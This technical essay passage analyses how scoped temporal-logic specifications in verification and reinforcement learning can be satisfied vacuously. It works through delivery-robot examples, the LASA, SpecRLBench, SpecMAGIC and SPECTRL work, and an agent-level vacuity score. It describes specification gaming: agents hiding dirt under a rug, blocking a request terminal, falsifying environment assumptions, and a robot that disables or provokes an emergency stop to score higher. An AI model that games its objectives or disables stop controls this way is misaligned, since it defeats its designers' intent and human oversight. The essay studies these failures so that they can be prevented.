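For the arbiter, one of the strengthenings contains G F g1, so the arbiter must have a trace on which client 1 eventually stops receiving grants. This excludes the alternating arbiter. For the delivery robot under G(Q → F P), one strengthening is G ¬Q, so the robot must have a trace with a pickup. This excludes the robot that never leaves its dock.

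One such trace guarantees little about the others. Suppose an operator may press a button in each state, and the robot picks up a parcel only if the operator presses it in all of the first ten states. This robot has a trace with a pickup, but if each press has a probability of one half, it picks up a parcel in only 1 run out of 1,024 and stays idle in the rest. Bloem and colleagues' program limits the number of states, which makes a solution that counts to ten less likely. But a robot that responds only to a press in the first state, and otherwise stays idle forever, needs very few states.

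Their program can also improve an already non-vacuous system by adding more witnesses, and the user decides when to stop. This process may have no natural end, since Bloem and colleagues credit Nir Piterman with insights into infinite chains of ever less vacuous systems. Adding witnesses also does not make a pickup frequent, because each witness can depend on an equally rare sequence of button presses.

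Adding F Q to the specification gives a much stronger guarantee, a pickup on every trace. This works only if the robot can bring about Q. If Q is a customer's request, the customer may never make one, so no system can guarantee that the formula holds. A compromise is to require a minimum probability of Q, but the program then needs the probability of each input. For a trained agent, one can estimate the probability of Q by counting the episodes in which it occurs.

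### Properties written by language models

Language models now write hardware specifications, and they also produce properties that hold vacuously. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that generates security properties for computer chips, removes those it classifies as vacuous and passes the rest to a model checker. The work mainly used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

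The pipeline generated 450 properties for eight components from two open-source chip designs. Ankireddy and colleagues counted 377 of them as relevant and correct. The vacuity screen removed 20 of these, or about 5%, leaving 357. This percentage is not comparable with Beer and colleagues' 20%, because here the language model itself classifies properties as vacuous or non-vacuous. Its prompts include nine theorems about vacuity as "rules" for deciding whether each property is non-vacuous. One theorem is Kupferman and Vardi's replacement test, but five are about how much computation various checks need, so a property cannot be tested against them.

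The wording of a property usually can't show whether it is vacuous, because vacuity depends on the design. One of the discarded properties says that if a counter is above 1, it must be one lower in the next clock cycle. Ankireddy and colleagues call it potentially vacuous, because the counter might be stuck at 0 or 1. A model checker could test whether the counter ever exceeds 1. If it never does, that may itself be the bug, and discarding the property removes evidence of it. The pipeline found five bugs in a faulty chip design from a hacking competition, but Ankireddy and colleagues say that more robust vacuity rules would help.

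### When a closed scope is a fault

None of these methods can tell whether a scope should have opened. Suppose a warehouse robot has the rules "after picking up a parcel, deliver it" and "after an emergency stop, do not move". Replacing the delivery or the movement reduces either rule to G ¬Q, where Q is the opening event, so the tool gives the same report for both rules when Q never occurs. But a day without pickups means that the robot did no work, while a day without emergency stops is a good day. The formulas do not express this difference, so whoever writes the specification has to, for instance by adding F Q to the parcel rule to require a pickup.

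Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, write that users find many vacuity reports highly informative but regard others as meaningless. This seems to contradict Beer and colleagues' claim that vacuous passes always point to a real problem. Part of the explanation may be that "never" covers more in model checking than in a recording. A model checker considers every trace of the model, including those on which someone presses the stop button. If the emergency-stop scope opens on none of them, the button may be disconnected, which is a serious fault. A recording covers only one run, where an unopened emergency-stop scope usually means that nobody needed to press the button.

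## One delivery task scored under different scope formulas

To make an idle robot fail, an author can add F Q ("a pickup occurs") to a scoped rule. Whether this is enough depends on the rule and on who controls Q. A small calculation with made-up probabilities shows why.

In each episode, the robot can pick up a parcel (Q), deliver it (P) or drop it on the way (D). The delivery point is too far from the shelf for a pickup and a delivery to fall in the same state. The robot follows one of three policies:

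- **Idle:** it never picks up a parcel, so the trace is { } { } { } { }.
- **Late:** it waits and picks up a parcel in the last state, so the trace is { } { } { } {Q}.
- **Carry:** it picks up a parcel at once and sets off. With probability 0.9 it delivers the parcel, as in {Q} { } {P} { }. With probability 0.1 it drops the parcel, as in {Q} {D} { } { }, and never delivers it.

The late policy must depend on the time step as well as the state. Bacchiani allows this when episodes have a fixed length, so a learner that uses such policies can find the late policy.

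The table gives each policy's satisfaction probability under two of the catalogue's formulas, response and absence "after Q", with and without an added demand.

| Formula | Idle | Late | Carry | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(Q → F P) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | idle |
| F Q ∧ G(Q → F P) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | carry |
| G(Q → G ¬D) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | idle or late |
| F Q ∧ G(Q → G ¬D) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | late |
| F(Q ∧ F P) ∧ G(Q → G ¬D) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | carry |

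Carry scores 0.9 in every row because a run with a drop violates all five formulas and a run with a delivery satisfies them all. The formulas differ only in how they score the two policies that never deliver anything.

### Opening the scope too late to matter

With F Q added, the response formula correctly rejects both the idle robot, which never picks up a parcel, and the late robot, which has no time left to deliver one.

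Adding F Q to the prohibition on drops changes which policy scores highest, but that policy is still useless. The late robot opens the scope in the last state, so the prohibition covers only that state and the robot can't break it. It scores 1, while a robot that does the job scores 0.9. SALT's keyword `required` gives the same scores.

One possible repair is to require the episode to continue after the pickup. Since X true is false in the last state, F(Q ∧ X true) requires a pickup before that state, and n nested X operators require one with at least n states remaining. This helps if the robot might drop the parcel at any moment. But if it drops parcels only while moving, it can pick one up, stand still for n states and still score 1.

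F(Q ∧ F P) closes this gap by requiring the delivery itself. It excludes the late robot and the one that stands still, and carry becomes the best of the policies considered here. However, it requires only one delivery. If each trip has an independent 10% risk of a drop, a robot scores 0.9 for making one trip, 0.81 for two and 0.729 for three. The best policy is therefore to deliver one parcel and then stop. The same is true under F Q ∧ G(Q → F P).

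A similar problem with unfinished pickups arises in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), which places a cleaning robot in a small simulated room with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot's reward came from a sensor that counted the cells that did not look dirty. This count rose as soon as the robot picked up dirt, whether or not the dirt ever reached the bin, and also when the robot covered dirt with a rug. An agent trained on this reward covered two patches and took nothing to the bin.

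Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covered patch and a cost of 1 if the robot was still carrying dirt at the final step. In training, each unit of cost took 2 points off the reward, and each pickup added 1. Osei also gave the agent demonstrations of correct deliveries. The new agent covered no patches and delivered two of the four.

Osei shows that in any episode, the total rise in the sensor count equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost. For the new agent, the count rose by 3 with 2 deliveries, so the total cost was 1. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have been holding a third patch of dirt when the episode ended. The penalty made such a pickup unprofitable but did not prevent it in this run, the only one Osei reports for the final policy.

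The penalty for carrying dirt at the final step works like the response formula, which also penalises a pickup without a delivery. Neither gives the robot an incentive to pick anything up. In Osei's room the sensor reward provides that incentive, and in the delivery task F Q or F(Q ∧ F P) must provide it.

### A scope that only a delivery can close

Suppose the author wants to forbid drops only while a delivery is under way, and writes "no drop between pickup and delivery". With P as the closing event, the formula for absence in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* becomes

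G((Q ∧ ¬P ∧ F P) → (¬D U P)).

| Rule against drops | Idle | Late | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between pickup and delivery | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After pickup until delivery | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Between pickup and delivery, with F Q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After pickup until delivery, with F Q | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Either rule, with F(Q ∧ F P) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

No trace that this robot can produce violates the "between" rule, so all three policies score 1 and a learner has no reason to prefer any of them. Only a delivery can close the scope, and the robot never delivers a dropped parcel. In every run with a drop, F P is therefore false after the pickup, and the rule does not apply.

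Under the "after pickup until delivery" version, G((Q ∧ ¬P) → (¬D W P)), a drop after pickup is an immediate violation even if no delivery follows, so carry scores 0.9 again. Idle and late still score 1 because neither ever drops anything.

The "between" rule has a worse effect if the robot can recover a dropped parcel. On the trace {Q} {D} {Q} {P}, the robot drops the parcel, picks it up again and delivers it. The delivery closes the scope that the first pickup opened, and the drop falls inside that scope, so the trace violates the rule. The robot would have complied if it had left the parcel on the floor, so a rule written to protect parcels would give it a reason to abandon the ones it drops.

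### Why another scope only moves the escape

If the robot avoids pickups, the author might require a pickup after some earlier event Q₀, such as the robot logging in for its shift. The new clause is G(Q₀ → F Q), "after each login, a pickup occurs".

This can't work if every clause is optional. Take any number of optional clauses, φ₁ to φₙ, and a trace τ on which none of their delimiters occurs. By the rule in *Property Specification Scopes*, each clause is true on τ, so their conjunction is true as well:

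τ ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.

If Q is one of the delimiters, τ does not contain Q. The conjunction is therefore compatible with G ¬Q, so by the test given at the start, it does not require Q.

The clause about logging in is also optional, with Q₀ as its delimiter. Adding it gives n + 1 optional clauses, and the same proof applies to them. A robot that logs in and then picks up nothing now scores 0, but one that never logs in scores 1, and one that logs in and carries a parcel scores 0.9. If the clause "after the robot leaves its charger, it logs in" is added, a robot can instead score 1 by never leaving its charger. However long the chain of such clauses, a robot can score 1 by avoiding the first event.

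A policy that is certain to avoid all the delimiters therefore satisfies the formula with probability 1, so if one exists, a learner cannot find a better policy.

The proof depends on every clause being optional and on some trace having no delimiters. A "before R" scope with a weak closing event and FRET's "not in M" scope both fail the first condition, because each covers the trace from its first state if the delimiter never occurs.

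A chain of scopes can end in the same way, with a clause that applies from the start of the trace. If the author adds F Q₀, the robot must log in. The clause about logging in then forces a pickup, and the response formula forces a delivery:

F Q₀ ∧ G(Q₀ → F Q) ∧ G(Q → F P) implies F P.

The chain can also end at an event that the environment guarantees. Suppose a bell rings at the start of every shift, whatever the robot does. Every run then contains a bell, so "after the bell, a pickup occurs" has the same effect as F Q, even though its scope is formally optional.

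*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) makes this kind of guarantee precise. It lets an agent rely on a formula about its environment only if the environment has a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the agent does. In the paper's example, a formula fails this test because it requires the agent to eventually perform a certain action, which the agent may decide not to do. "The robot eventually logs in" fails for the same reason, but "the bell eventually rings" can pass. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls assumptions that pass such a test "ensurable", because the controller has no strategy that falsifies them.

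### When customers control the opening event

So far the robot has controlled Q. Now let Q be a customer's request, made at a terminal in the warehouse, and let P be the delivery that serves it. Each episode has at most one request, which arrives with probability 0.6, and a robot that tries to serve it succeeds with probability 0.9. The robot can also ignore requests, or park in front of the terminal so that nobody can make one.

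| Policy | G(Q → F P) | F Q ∧ G(Q → F P) | Only runs with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| Ignore | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Block | 1 | 0 | undefined |

Suppose a robot that serves requests gets no request in 40% of its runs and succeeds in 90% of the others. The response formula counts the runs without a request as successes, so the robot scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94. Adding F Q makes those runs failures, which lowers the score to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If we count only runs with a request, the score is 0.54/0.6 = 0.9. The blocking robot has no such runs, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined.

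Write r for the probability of a request and s for the probability that the robot serves it. The three scores are then:

- response formula: 1 − r(1 − s)
- response formula with F Q: r × s
- only runs with a request: s

As long as the robot can't affect r, all three formulas rank policies in the same order, because each score rises with s. Once it can change r, a robot that sometimes fails can raise its score under the response formula by making requests rarer, but with F Q added it raises its score by making them more common, even by provoking requests that nobody needs.

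Under the response formula, a learning robot has the most to gain from blocking early in training, when it serves few requests. Blocking raises its score from 0.46 to 1 if it serves 10% of requests, but only from 0.94 to 1 if it serves 90%.

### Treating the request as an assumption

No robot can guarantee F Q ∧ G(Q → F P) if only the customer can bring about Q. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) repair such specifications in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*. They find an assumption ψ about the environment and synthesise a system for "ψ → specification" instead. They want ψ to constrain only the environment and to be as weak as possible.

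Here the natural assumption is F Q, "a request occurs". The repaired specification is

F Q → (F Q ∧ G(Q → F P)).

But moving the demand for Q into an assumption produces a formula equivalent to the original response formula. Both are true on a trace without a request. On a trace with one, both are true exactly when a delivery follows every request. The formula therefore no longer requires Q to occur, and blocking is acceptable again.

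Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one of the players. In one of their formal examples, a system must grant every request in the next step. The environment is assumed to keep sending requests forever, but never to repeat a request before receiving a grant. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment can only wait forever or repeat the request too early, and either breaks the assumption. The system can therefore force a violation without any physical way to block requests.

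Synthesis programs produce such systems in practice. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot that must keep visiting two corners of a small maze. The specification assumes that a moving obstacle will keep visiting the other two. The synthesis tool slugs returned a strategy in which the robot moves into one of the obstacle's corners, or into the passage between the two halves of the maze, and stays there. The robot never completes its task, but it also prevents the obstacle from visiting both of its corners, so the assumption is false and the specification holds.

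Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement, which they call non-conflictingness, that the environment must still have some way to fulfil its assumption after any finite part of a run. With it, their program returns a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to pass and then visits its own corners. They also show that no formula about single traces can express the requirement, because it concerns what else could have happened. For example, a trace without a request is the same whether the robot blocked the terminal or nobody came.

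This requirement would exclude a delivery robot that permanently blocks the terminal, but not one that usually blocks it while always leaving some chance of a later request. If the second robot reduced the probability of a request from 0.6 to 0.01, it would score 0.999 under the response formula.

### Counting only the runs with a request

Scoring only the runs with a request seems to avoid both problems, since the score, s, does not depend on r. It is a conditional probability:

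Pr(robot serves the request | a request occurs) = Pr(a request occurs and the robot serves it) / Pr(a request occurs).

Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) use ratios of this kind in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* and consider only policies that give the condition a positive probability. This excludes a robot that blocks every request, but not one that blocks only some. Suppose half of the requests come from nearby customers, whom the robot always serves, and half from distant ones, whom it serves with probability 0.8. A robot that accepts all requests scores 0.9. If it blocks requests from distant customers, it scores 1, although it makes a delivery in 30% of episodes instead of 54%.

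Baier and colleagues give an example in which deliberate failure raises a conditional score. In one version, half of the runs earn 10 points and reach the goal. In the other half, the agent can go straight to the goal without earning any points, or take a gamble that may end the run in failure. The score is the average number of points over the runs that reach the goal. An agent that always goes straight to the goal averages 5. If it instead keeps gambling until it fails, those runs no longer count and the average rises to 10. The best policy does slightly better by gambling up to 12 times before going to the goal, so it has to keep track of its attempts.

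These distortions arise because the agent can influence the condition. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2016) rules this out by requiring that the condition mention only the system's inputs, which follow a fixed probability distribution. The condition must also have a positive probability. The score is then always defined, and the system can't raise it by changing which runs count. The paper's algorithm restarts a run once the condition can no longer be met. In the warehouse, this would mean repeating each episode that ends without a request, and it would take about 1.7 episodes on average to get one that counts. This method would be fair for a robot that can't reach the terminal.

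If the robot can reach the terminal, the author could score runs without a request between success and failure. Bloem and colleagues discuss a payoff table that can be used this way. With "a request occurs" as the assumption and "the robot serves the request" as the guarantee, the table gives 2 points for a served request, 1 for a run without a request and 0 for a request that the robot fails to serve. The serving robot averages 2 × 0.54 + 0.4 = 1.48 points, the blocking robot 1 and the ignoring robot 0.4.

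The average is 1 + r(2s − 1), so serving beats blocking only if the robot serves more than half of the requests. A robot that serves only a third of them early in training averages 0.8 and would score higher by blocking. Awarding 10 points for a served request instead of 2 would lower the break-even point from one half to one tenth. Blocking would then be less of an advantage early in training, but a robot that can't serve any requests yet would still score higher by blocking.

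### When to demand the opening event

F Q should be added when the agent can bring about Q and a run without Q is a failure. A parcel pickup meets both conditions. The agent need not succeed every time. If the robot's gripper works in only 80% of episodes, no policy can score above 0.8, but a robot that tries to pick up parcels still scores higher than one that doesn't. If the scoped rule is a prohibition, the author should also require the intended result, as F(Q ∧ F P) does, because otherwise the robot can open the scope in the last state.

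When only the environment can bring about Q, F Q penalizes the agent for events it can't cause. In the request example, every policy that leaves the terminal alone scores 0 in 40% of episodes. This doesn't change which of these policies is best, but it makes the scores misleading. Even a perfect robot scores only 0.6, so a pass mark of 0.9 would be impossible to reach. A robot that serves 95% of requests in a quiet warehouse, where r = 0.3, scores 0.285, which is lower than the 0.3 scored by a robot that serves only half of them in a busier warehouse, where r = 0.6.

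In that case, the response formula without F Q is enough for training, and the conditional score is better for comparing robots. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar principle when an environment stops behaving as its designers assumed. In one experiment, a submarine's oxygen starts to run out twice as fast as expected. The repair weakens only the goals the submarine can no longer reach and keeps the rule that it must never run out of oxygen. If requests became impossible, the corresponding repair would drop F Q and keep the requirement to serve any request that did arrive.

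The hardest case is an event that the agent can prevent but not cause, like a request at a terminal that the robot can block. The robot gains by blocking requests if the formula omits F Q, but adding F Q lowers its score on days when no request would have come anyway. If the author knows how the robot could block requests, a global prohibition on that action solves the problem. With G ¬(robot parked at the terminal) added to the response formula, the serving robot still scores 0.94 and the blocking robot scores 0. If the author can't list every way of blocking, they need to report the share of episodes with a request alongside the conditional score, and compare that share with the share when the robot is switched off.

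## Task languages that make each event a goal

In the delivery example, the scoped rule needed the extra formula F(Q ∧ F P) so that a robot that never delivers would fail. Some languages designed for reinforcement learning don't need this addition because they define a task as a list of events for the agent to bring about.

### SPECTRL

An early example is SPECTRL, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2019) introduced in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. One of their tasks is for a quadcopter to fly to a location q, take a photograph and return to its owner at p, without hitting a building O or running out of fuel:

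achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0).

The language has four constructs. In the table, ζ is a run with states s₀ to sₜ₋₁, ζ[0:i] is the part before state i, and ζ[i:t] is the part from state i onwards.

| Construct | Formal meaning | In words |
|---|---|---|
| achieve b | b(sᵢ) for some i < t | b is true at some point |
| φ ensuring b | φ(ζ), and b(sᵢ) for all i < t | φ holds and b is true throughout |
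| φ₁; φ₂ | φ₁(ζ[0:i]) and φ₂(ζ[i:t]) for some i < t | φ₁ holds on the first part of the run and φ₂ on the rest |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | φ₁(ζ) or φ₂(ζ) | at least one of them holds |

If Q is the pickup and P the delivery, "achieve Q; achieve P" requires that the run can be split into two parts, with a pickup in the first and a delivery in the second. A run that lacks either event can't be split this way, so the specification requires both. In LTL it is F(Q ∧ X F P), which is slightly stricter than F(Q ∧ F P) because the delivery must come in a later state than the pickup.

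If none of the goals in a specification is true while the robot idles, every "achieve" is false on an idle run. "Ensuring" only adds a condition, a sequence is true only if both of its parts are, and a choice such as "achieve Q or achieve P" is true only if at least one of its options is. The whole specification is therefore false on an idle run too.

There is a way around this. SPECTRL lets the user define any function of the state as a basic predicate, including one that is always true. A writer can therefore make the pickup optional again:

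(achieve true ensuring ¬Q) or (achieve Q; achieve P).

An idle robot satisfies the first option, but the writer has to permit this explicitly, whereas in the catalogue of specification patterns it is the default.

### Nested formulas

Researchers who use LTL for learning tasks often write nested formulas such as ¬a U (b ∧ F c), which combines three requirements:

- a must not occur before b.
- b must occur.
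- c must occur at the same time as b or later.

The formula requires b for the same reason that ¬Q U (Q ∧ F P) requires Q. It also requires c, because F c is false in every state of a trace where c never occurs. It does not require a, since the trace {b} {c} satisfies it. In SALT's terms, b is a required delimiter both as the closing event of the prohibition on a and as the opening event of the duty to reach c.

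When one prohibition is nested inside another, the formula's meaning depends on which b starts the inner one. One of the formulas in SpecRLBench, the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, is ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)). The trace {b} {c} {b} {d} satisfies it, although the formula appears to forbid c between b and d. The agent can enter c and then return to b, and the prohibition on c applies only from the second b. Replacing ¬a with ¬(a ∨ b) on the left of the outer until fixes this, because only the first b can then open the scope. The catalogue's formula for precedence "after Q" has the same fault and can be repaired in the same way.

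### What current task sets contain

SpecRLBench, published in April 2026, tests whether agents can follow formulas they did not see in training. Its tasks take place in a grid of letters, a room with coloured zones and a robot arm's workspace. The main list has 63 formulas, grouped below. In the examples, b, g, m and y stand for the blue, green, magenta and yellow zones.

| Kind | Formulas | Example | Demand every goal event |
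|---|---|---|---|
| Finite tasks | 39 | ¬(g ∨ y) U (m ∧ (¬g U b)) | 33 |
| Response | 9 | G F b ∧ G(b → F g) ∧ G ¬(y ∨ m) | 9 |
| Recurrence | 9 | G F b ∧ G F g ∧ G ¬(y ∨ m) | 9 |
| Persistence | 6 | F G y ∧ G ¬(g ∨ b ∨ m) | 6 |
| All | 63 | | 57 |

The other six formulas let the agent choose, for example between visiting e and visiting k before going on to h, but they still require it to reach something. Only the nine response formulas contain an implication, and each also requires its trigger to occur infinitely often, so none of the 63 formulas leaves an opening event optional.

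A task that requires the trigger to occur can sometimes be written without a conditional. If an agent visits blue infinitely often and visits green after every visit to blue, it visits green infinitely often. Conversely, if it visits both infinitely often, every visit to blue has a later visit to green. The response and recurrence examples in the table are therefore equivalent. The same holds for the other two pairs of formulas for a single robot among the zones, so the three response tasks are equivalent to the three recurrence tasks.

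The response formulas for the letter grid still have a conditional part. One of them requires the agent to visit *a* infinitely often and, after each visit, to avoid *d* until it reaches *e*. The agent therefore cannot escape the prohibition by never visiting *a*, but it can visit *a* rarely.

The same four authors published a method for teams of robots in October 2026. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMAGIC*, give each robot its own task and add requirements that link the robots. Two of their operators state that one event must precede another:

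- "α Req β" means ¬α U β, so β must occur before the first α.
- "α EachReq β" means that each separate occurrence of α needs its own β, after any earlier α.

Neither Req nor EachReq implies the other, although EachReq sounds stronger. One suggested use is to make robots confirm that an item is in stock before they retrieve it. If no robot confirms or retrieves anything, the trace violates "retrieve Req confirm", which requires a confirmation, but satisfies "retrieve EachReq confirm", which applies only to retrievals. If the robots confirm once and then retrieve on two separate occasions, the trace satisfies Req but violates EachReq.

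EachReq is thus an optional scope like those in the catalogue. It appears in three of the 15 formulas from which Guo and colleagues build their infinite tasks. Another nine require individual robots to keep visiting two zones and avoid a third. The last three only limit how many robots may visit a zone, so an idle team satisfies them. In every task with an EachReq clause, the formulas for individual robots require each event that triggers the clause. For example, robot 0 may enter the blue zone only if robot 1 has visited the green zone since robot 0's last visit to blue, and robot 0's own task is to keep returning to blue.

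These counts cover only what one research group tests, so they don't show what every LTL user writes. SpecRLBench does, however, adapt its environments from earlier work by others.

### How well agents satisfy them

Agents can now satisfy required sequences reliably. On finite tasks in the coloured zones, the best method in SpecRLBench, GenZ-LTL, succeeded in 98% of runs with formulas like those in training and in 96% with longer, unfamiliar ones. DeepLTL, which also breaks formulas into subgoals, succeeded in 84% and 71%. The older method LTL2Action fell from 58% to 4%.

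The infinite tasks have no success rate, because no finite episode can show that an agent will visit a zone infinitely often. Guo and colleagues instead report how often the agent broke a prohibition and, for the remaining runs, how often it visited an accepting state of the automaton. These are the results for a single robot among the zones:

| Method | Violations, response | Violations, recurrence | Accepting visits, response | Accepting visits, recurrence |
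|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 44% | 46% | 30.4 | 30.3 |
| DeepLTL | 32% | 34% | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| GenZ-LTL | 5% | 4% | 55.8 | 54.9 |

The two kinds of task are the same three tasks written as different formulas, so the comparison shows only that these methods perform equally well with either way of writing them. It doesn't show how they handle a duty whose trigger can be avoided.

In the letter grid, where the two kinds really differ, DeepLTL had violations in 21% of response runs and 37% of recurrence runs. The recurrence formulas also forbid six letters throughout, compared with four for the response formulas, so the gap is not good evidence that conditional duties are easier.

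The violation rate alone would also reward inactivity. A robot that stands still in an empty part of the room never enters a forbidden zone, so its violation rate is zero. Only the number of accepting visits shows that it is doing nothing.

Guo and colleagues report that teams of three robots had a 96% success rate on unfamiliar finite tasks when each robot had only its own formula, and 84% when Req clauses linked the robots. On infinite tasks, adding EachReq clauses raised the violation rate from 5% to 15% and cut accepting visits from 10.7 to 6.0. Guo and colleagues attribute the change to the difficulty of coordination. The robots had to keep triggering the clauses, so the result shows how well they carry out conditional duties, not whether they would choose to avoid them.

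### What a required sequence costs

A conditional duty should count as fulfilled if its condition never arises, so it has to be true on a run where nothing happens. A sequence of goals that each require an event is false on such a run, so it cannot express the duty. Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, mention a robot that needs to make dinner only if it bought groceries in the afternoon. Their method uses SPECTRL, where the natural translation, "achieve groceries; achieve dinner", makes buying groceries compulsory.

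The mistake could be dangerous in a safety rule. If someone writes "after an emergency stop, wait for a reset" as "achieve stop; achieve reset", the robot can succeed only in episodes with an emergency stop, so it has a reason to cause one.

A sequence also fails completely if one of its events is impossible. Suppose a robot must deliver two parcels and the second is missing from the shelf. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of 0, so a robot that delivers the first parcel scores the same as one that stays on its dock. Even if each of five events is independently possible in 90% of episodes, no policy can score above 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

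A choice helps when another event is an acceptable substitute. In Shukla and colleagues' example, an agent may collect either of two keys before opening a door. But a choice cannot express "deliver the second parcel too, if you can". Any run that delivers both parcels also delivers the first, so "deliver the first, or deliver both" is equivalent to "deliver the first".

SpecMAGIC's planner checks only whether the logical conditions of the robots' subtasks are compatible, not whether a robot can physically reach a goal. It makes a new plan only when some part of the specification changes state. If the plan sends a robot to an unreachable blue zone when yellow would also have satisfied the formula, the robot may keep trying to reach blue until another robot's progress triggers a new plan. Req clauses can also make one robot's failure cause another's. In one task, robot 0 has to visit blue,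 but only after robot 1 has visited green, so if robot 1 can't reach green, robot 0 fails as well.

Long sequences also make learning harder. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in the tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a warehouse robot rewarded only on arrival may explore for a long time before it receives a reward, and that complex specifications make this worse. If an untrained robot reaches each next event with probability 0.1, it completes a sequence of five events in one episode out of 100,000.

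SPECTRL addresses this by rewarding partial progress. Its compiler builds an automaton that records which goals the agent has reached, and scores an unfinished run as

closeness + 2C(d − D) + B.

"Closeness" measures how near the agent came to its next goal and lies between −C and C. The number d counts the stages completed, D is the number of stages in the longest path through the automaton, and B is a lower bound on the score of a finished run. Each further stage adds 2C, enough to outweigh any difference in closeness. An unfinished run always scores below B. An idle robot therefore gets no credit for completed stages, and a robot still gains by reaching the earlier goals even if the last one is impossible.

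In the original experiments, a simulated robot with limited fuel had to visit up to five places in order within 40 steps. With these partial rewards, it learned to succeed nearly every time in all five training runs when the task had up to three places, and in four of the five runs when it had four or five. Without them, it could learn only if it happened to try a policy that completed the whole task.

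Shukla and colleagues instead train a separate policy for each step. A "teacher" program chooses which step the agent practises next and drops steps that no longer look useful, such as those on a route that uses the more distant key. In their experiments, this method needed far fewer interactions with the environment than training on all the steps.

Long sequences remain difficult even when an agent learns each step well. An agent that succeeds at each step with probability 0.98 completes ten steps only 82% of the time. In SpecRLBench, the success of LTL2Action, DeepLTL and a third method fell steadily as sequences grew from two goals to ten, although all three received a reward for every goal reached. Guo and colleagues attribute part of this decline to the unfamiliar formulas.

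Another approach is to change the specification. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2026) search for a more detailed specification that implies the original. Such a refinement still requires every event that the original requires. But the response formula G(Q → F P) does not require Q to occur, so a refinement can forbid Q altogether. For example, G ¬Q, "never pick anything up", implies G(Q → F P).

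### A required sequence with conditional clauses

An author can combine the two forms by using a sequence for the work and conditional clauses for safety. In SPECTRL, a rule about keeping the parcel level while carrying it fits into an "ensuring" clause:

(achieve Q; achieve P) ensuring (¬holding ∨ level).

The condition ¬holding ∨ level means "if holding, then level", and it has to cover the whole task. If "ensuring level" applies only to the delivery, as in "achieve Q; (achieve P ensuring level)", the robot can tilt the parcel straight after the pickup. SPECTRL lets the policy choose where the first part ends and the second begins. On a run with a pickup, a tilt, a level state and a delivery, that point can come after the tilt, so the first part contains the pickup and the second is level throughout.

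In LTL, the mixed form is F(Q ∧ F P) together with one formula for each safety rule. A rule's scope remains optional if the sequence doesn't require the rule's trigger to occur.

| Conditional clause | Does the sequence force the trigger? | What the robot can still avoid |
|---|---|---|
| After a pickup, never drop a parcel | yes, once | further pickups |
| While holding a parcel, keep it level | only if every pickup involves holding | holding the parcel, for instance by pushing it |
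| After an emergency stop, stay still until the reset | no | the emergency stop |

The middle row depends on what the labels measure. In SpecRLBench's robot-arm tasks, the events are the gripper's visits to coloured regions, and the benchmark leaves out grasping. If such a visit stood for a pickup, the robot could complete the sequence without holding anything, and the rule about keeping the parcel level would be vacuously true.

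The emergency-stop rule should stay optional, because the task should not require an emergency. But the rule can conflict with the required delivery. Suppose someone presses the stop button before the delivery in 10% of episodes and does not reset it, and the robot otherwise delivers with probability 0.9. A robot that obeys the button scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because it makes no delivery in the stopped episodes, while a robot that disables the button beforehand scores 0.9.

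The author could waive the delivery requirement after a stop by replacing F(Q ∧ F P) with F(Q ∧ F P) ∨ F stop. The obedient robot then scores 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91, slightly more than the robot that disables the button. But a robot that presses the button itself and stands still scores 1. Counting "stop" only when a person presses the button prevents this, although the robot could still gain by provoking someone into pressing it.

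## Trained agents that avoid the triggering event

The robots in SpecMAGIC's tests could not avoid their conditional duties. Bacchiani trained agents that could. The main task uses FrozenLake, a standard small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole in the ice. Bacchiani labelled one square "act" and another "reset", and used the specification

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

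An agent that stands still fails because it never reaches the goal, but an agent can reach the goal without stepping on `act`. Two of the possible paths take eight moves each and avoid every hole. One crosses `act` and later `reset`, and the other never crosses `act`. Both satisfy the specification and earn the same task reward.

The last clause is the response formula, with act as the opening event. If the agent returns to act after its last reset, this formula fails while the catalogue's "reset exists after act" still holds, as with the robot that kept its second parcel. Neither formula requires act to occur, so the path that never reaches act satisfies both.

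### Measuring whether the clause mattered

To find out whether the reset clause mattered on a successful trace, Bacchiani uses the replacement test from model checking. Replacing reset with "false" turns the specification φ into a stricter formula, φ⁺:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act.

A trace that satisfies φ⁺ would have succeeded even if reset had been impossible, so the clause was vacuous on that trace. A policy's conditional vacuity score is the probability of this among its successful traces:

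V(π) = Pr(τ ⊨ φ⁺ | τ ⊨ φ).

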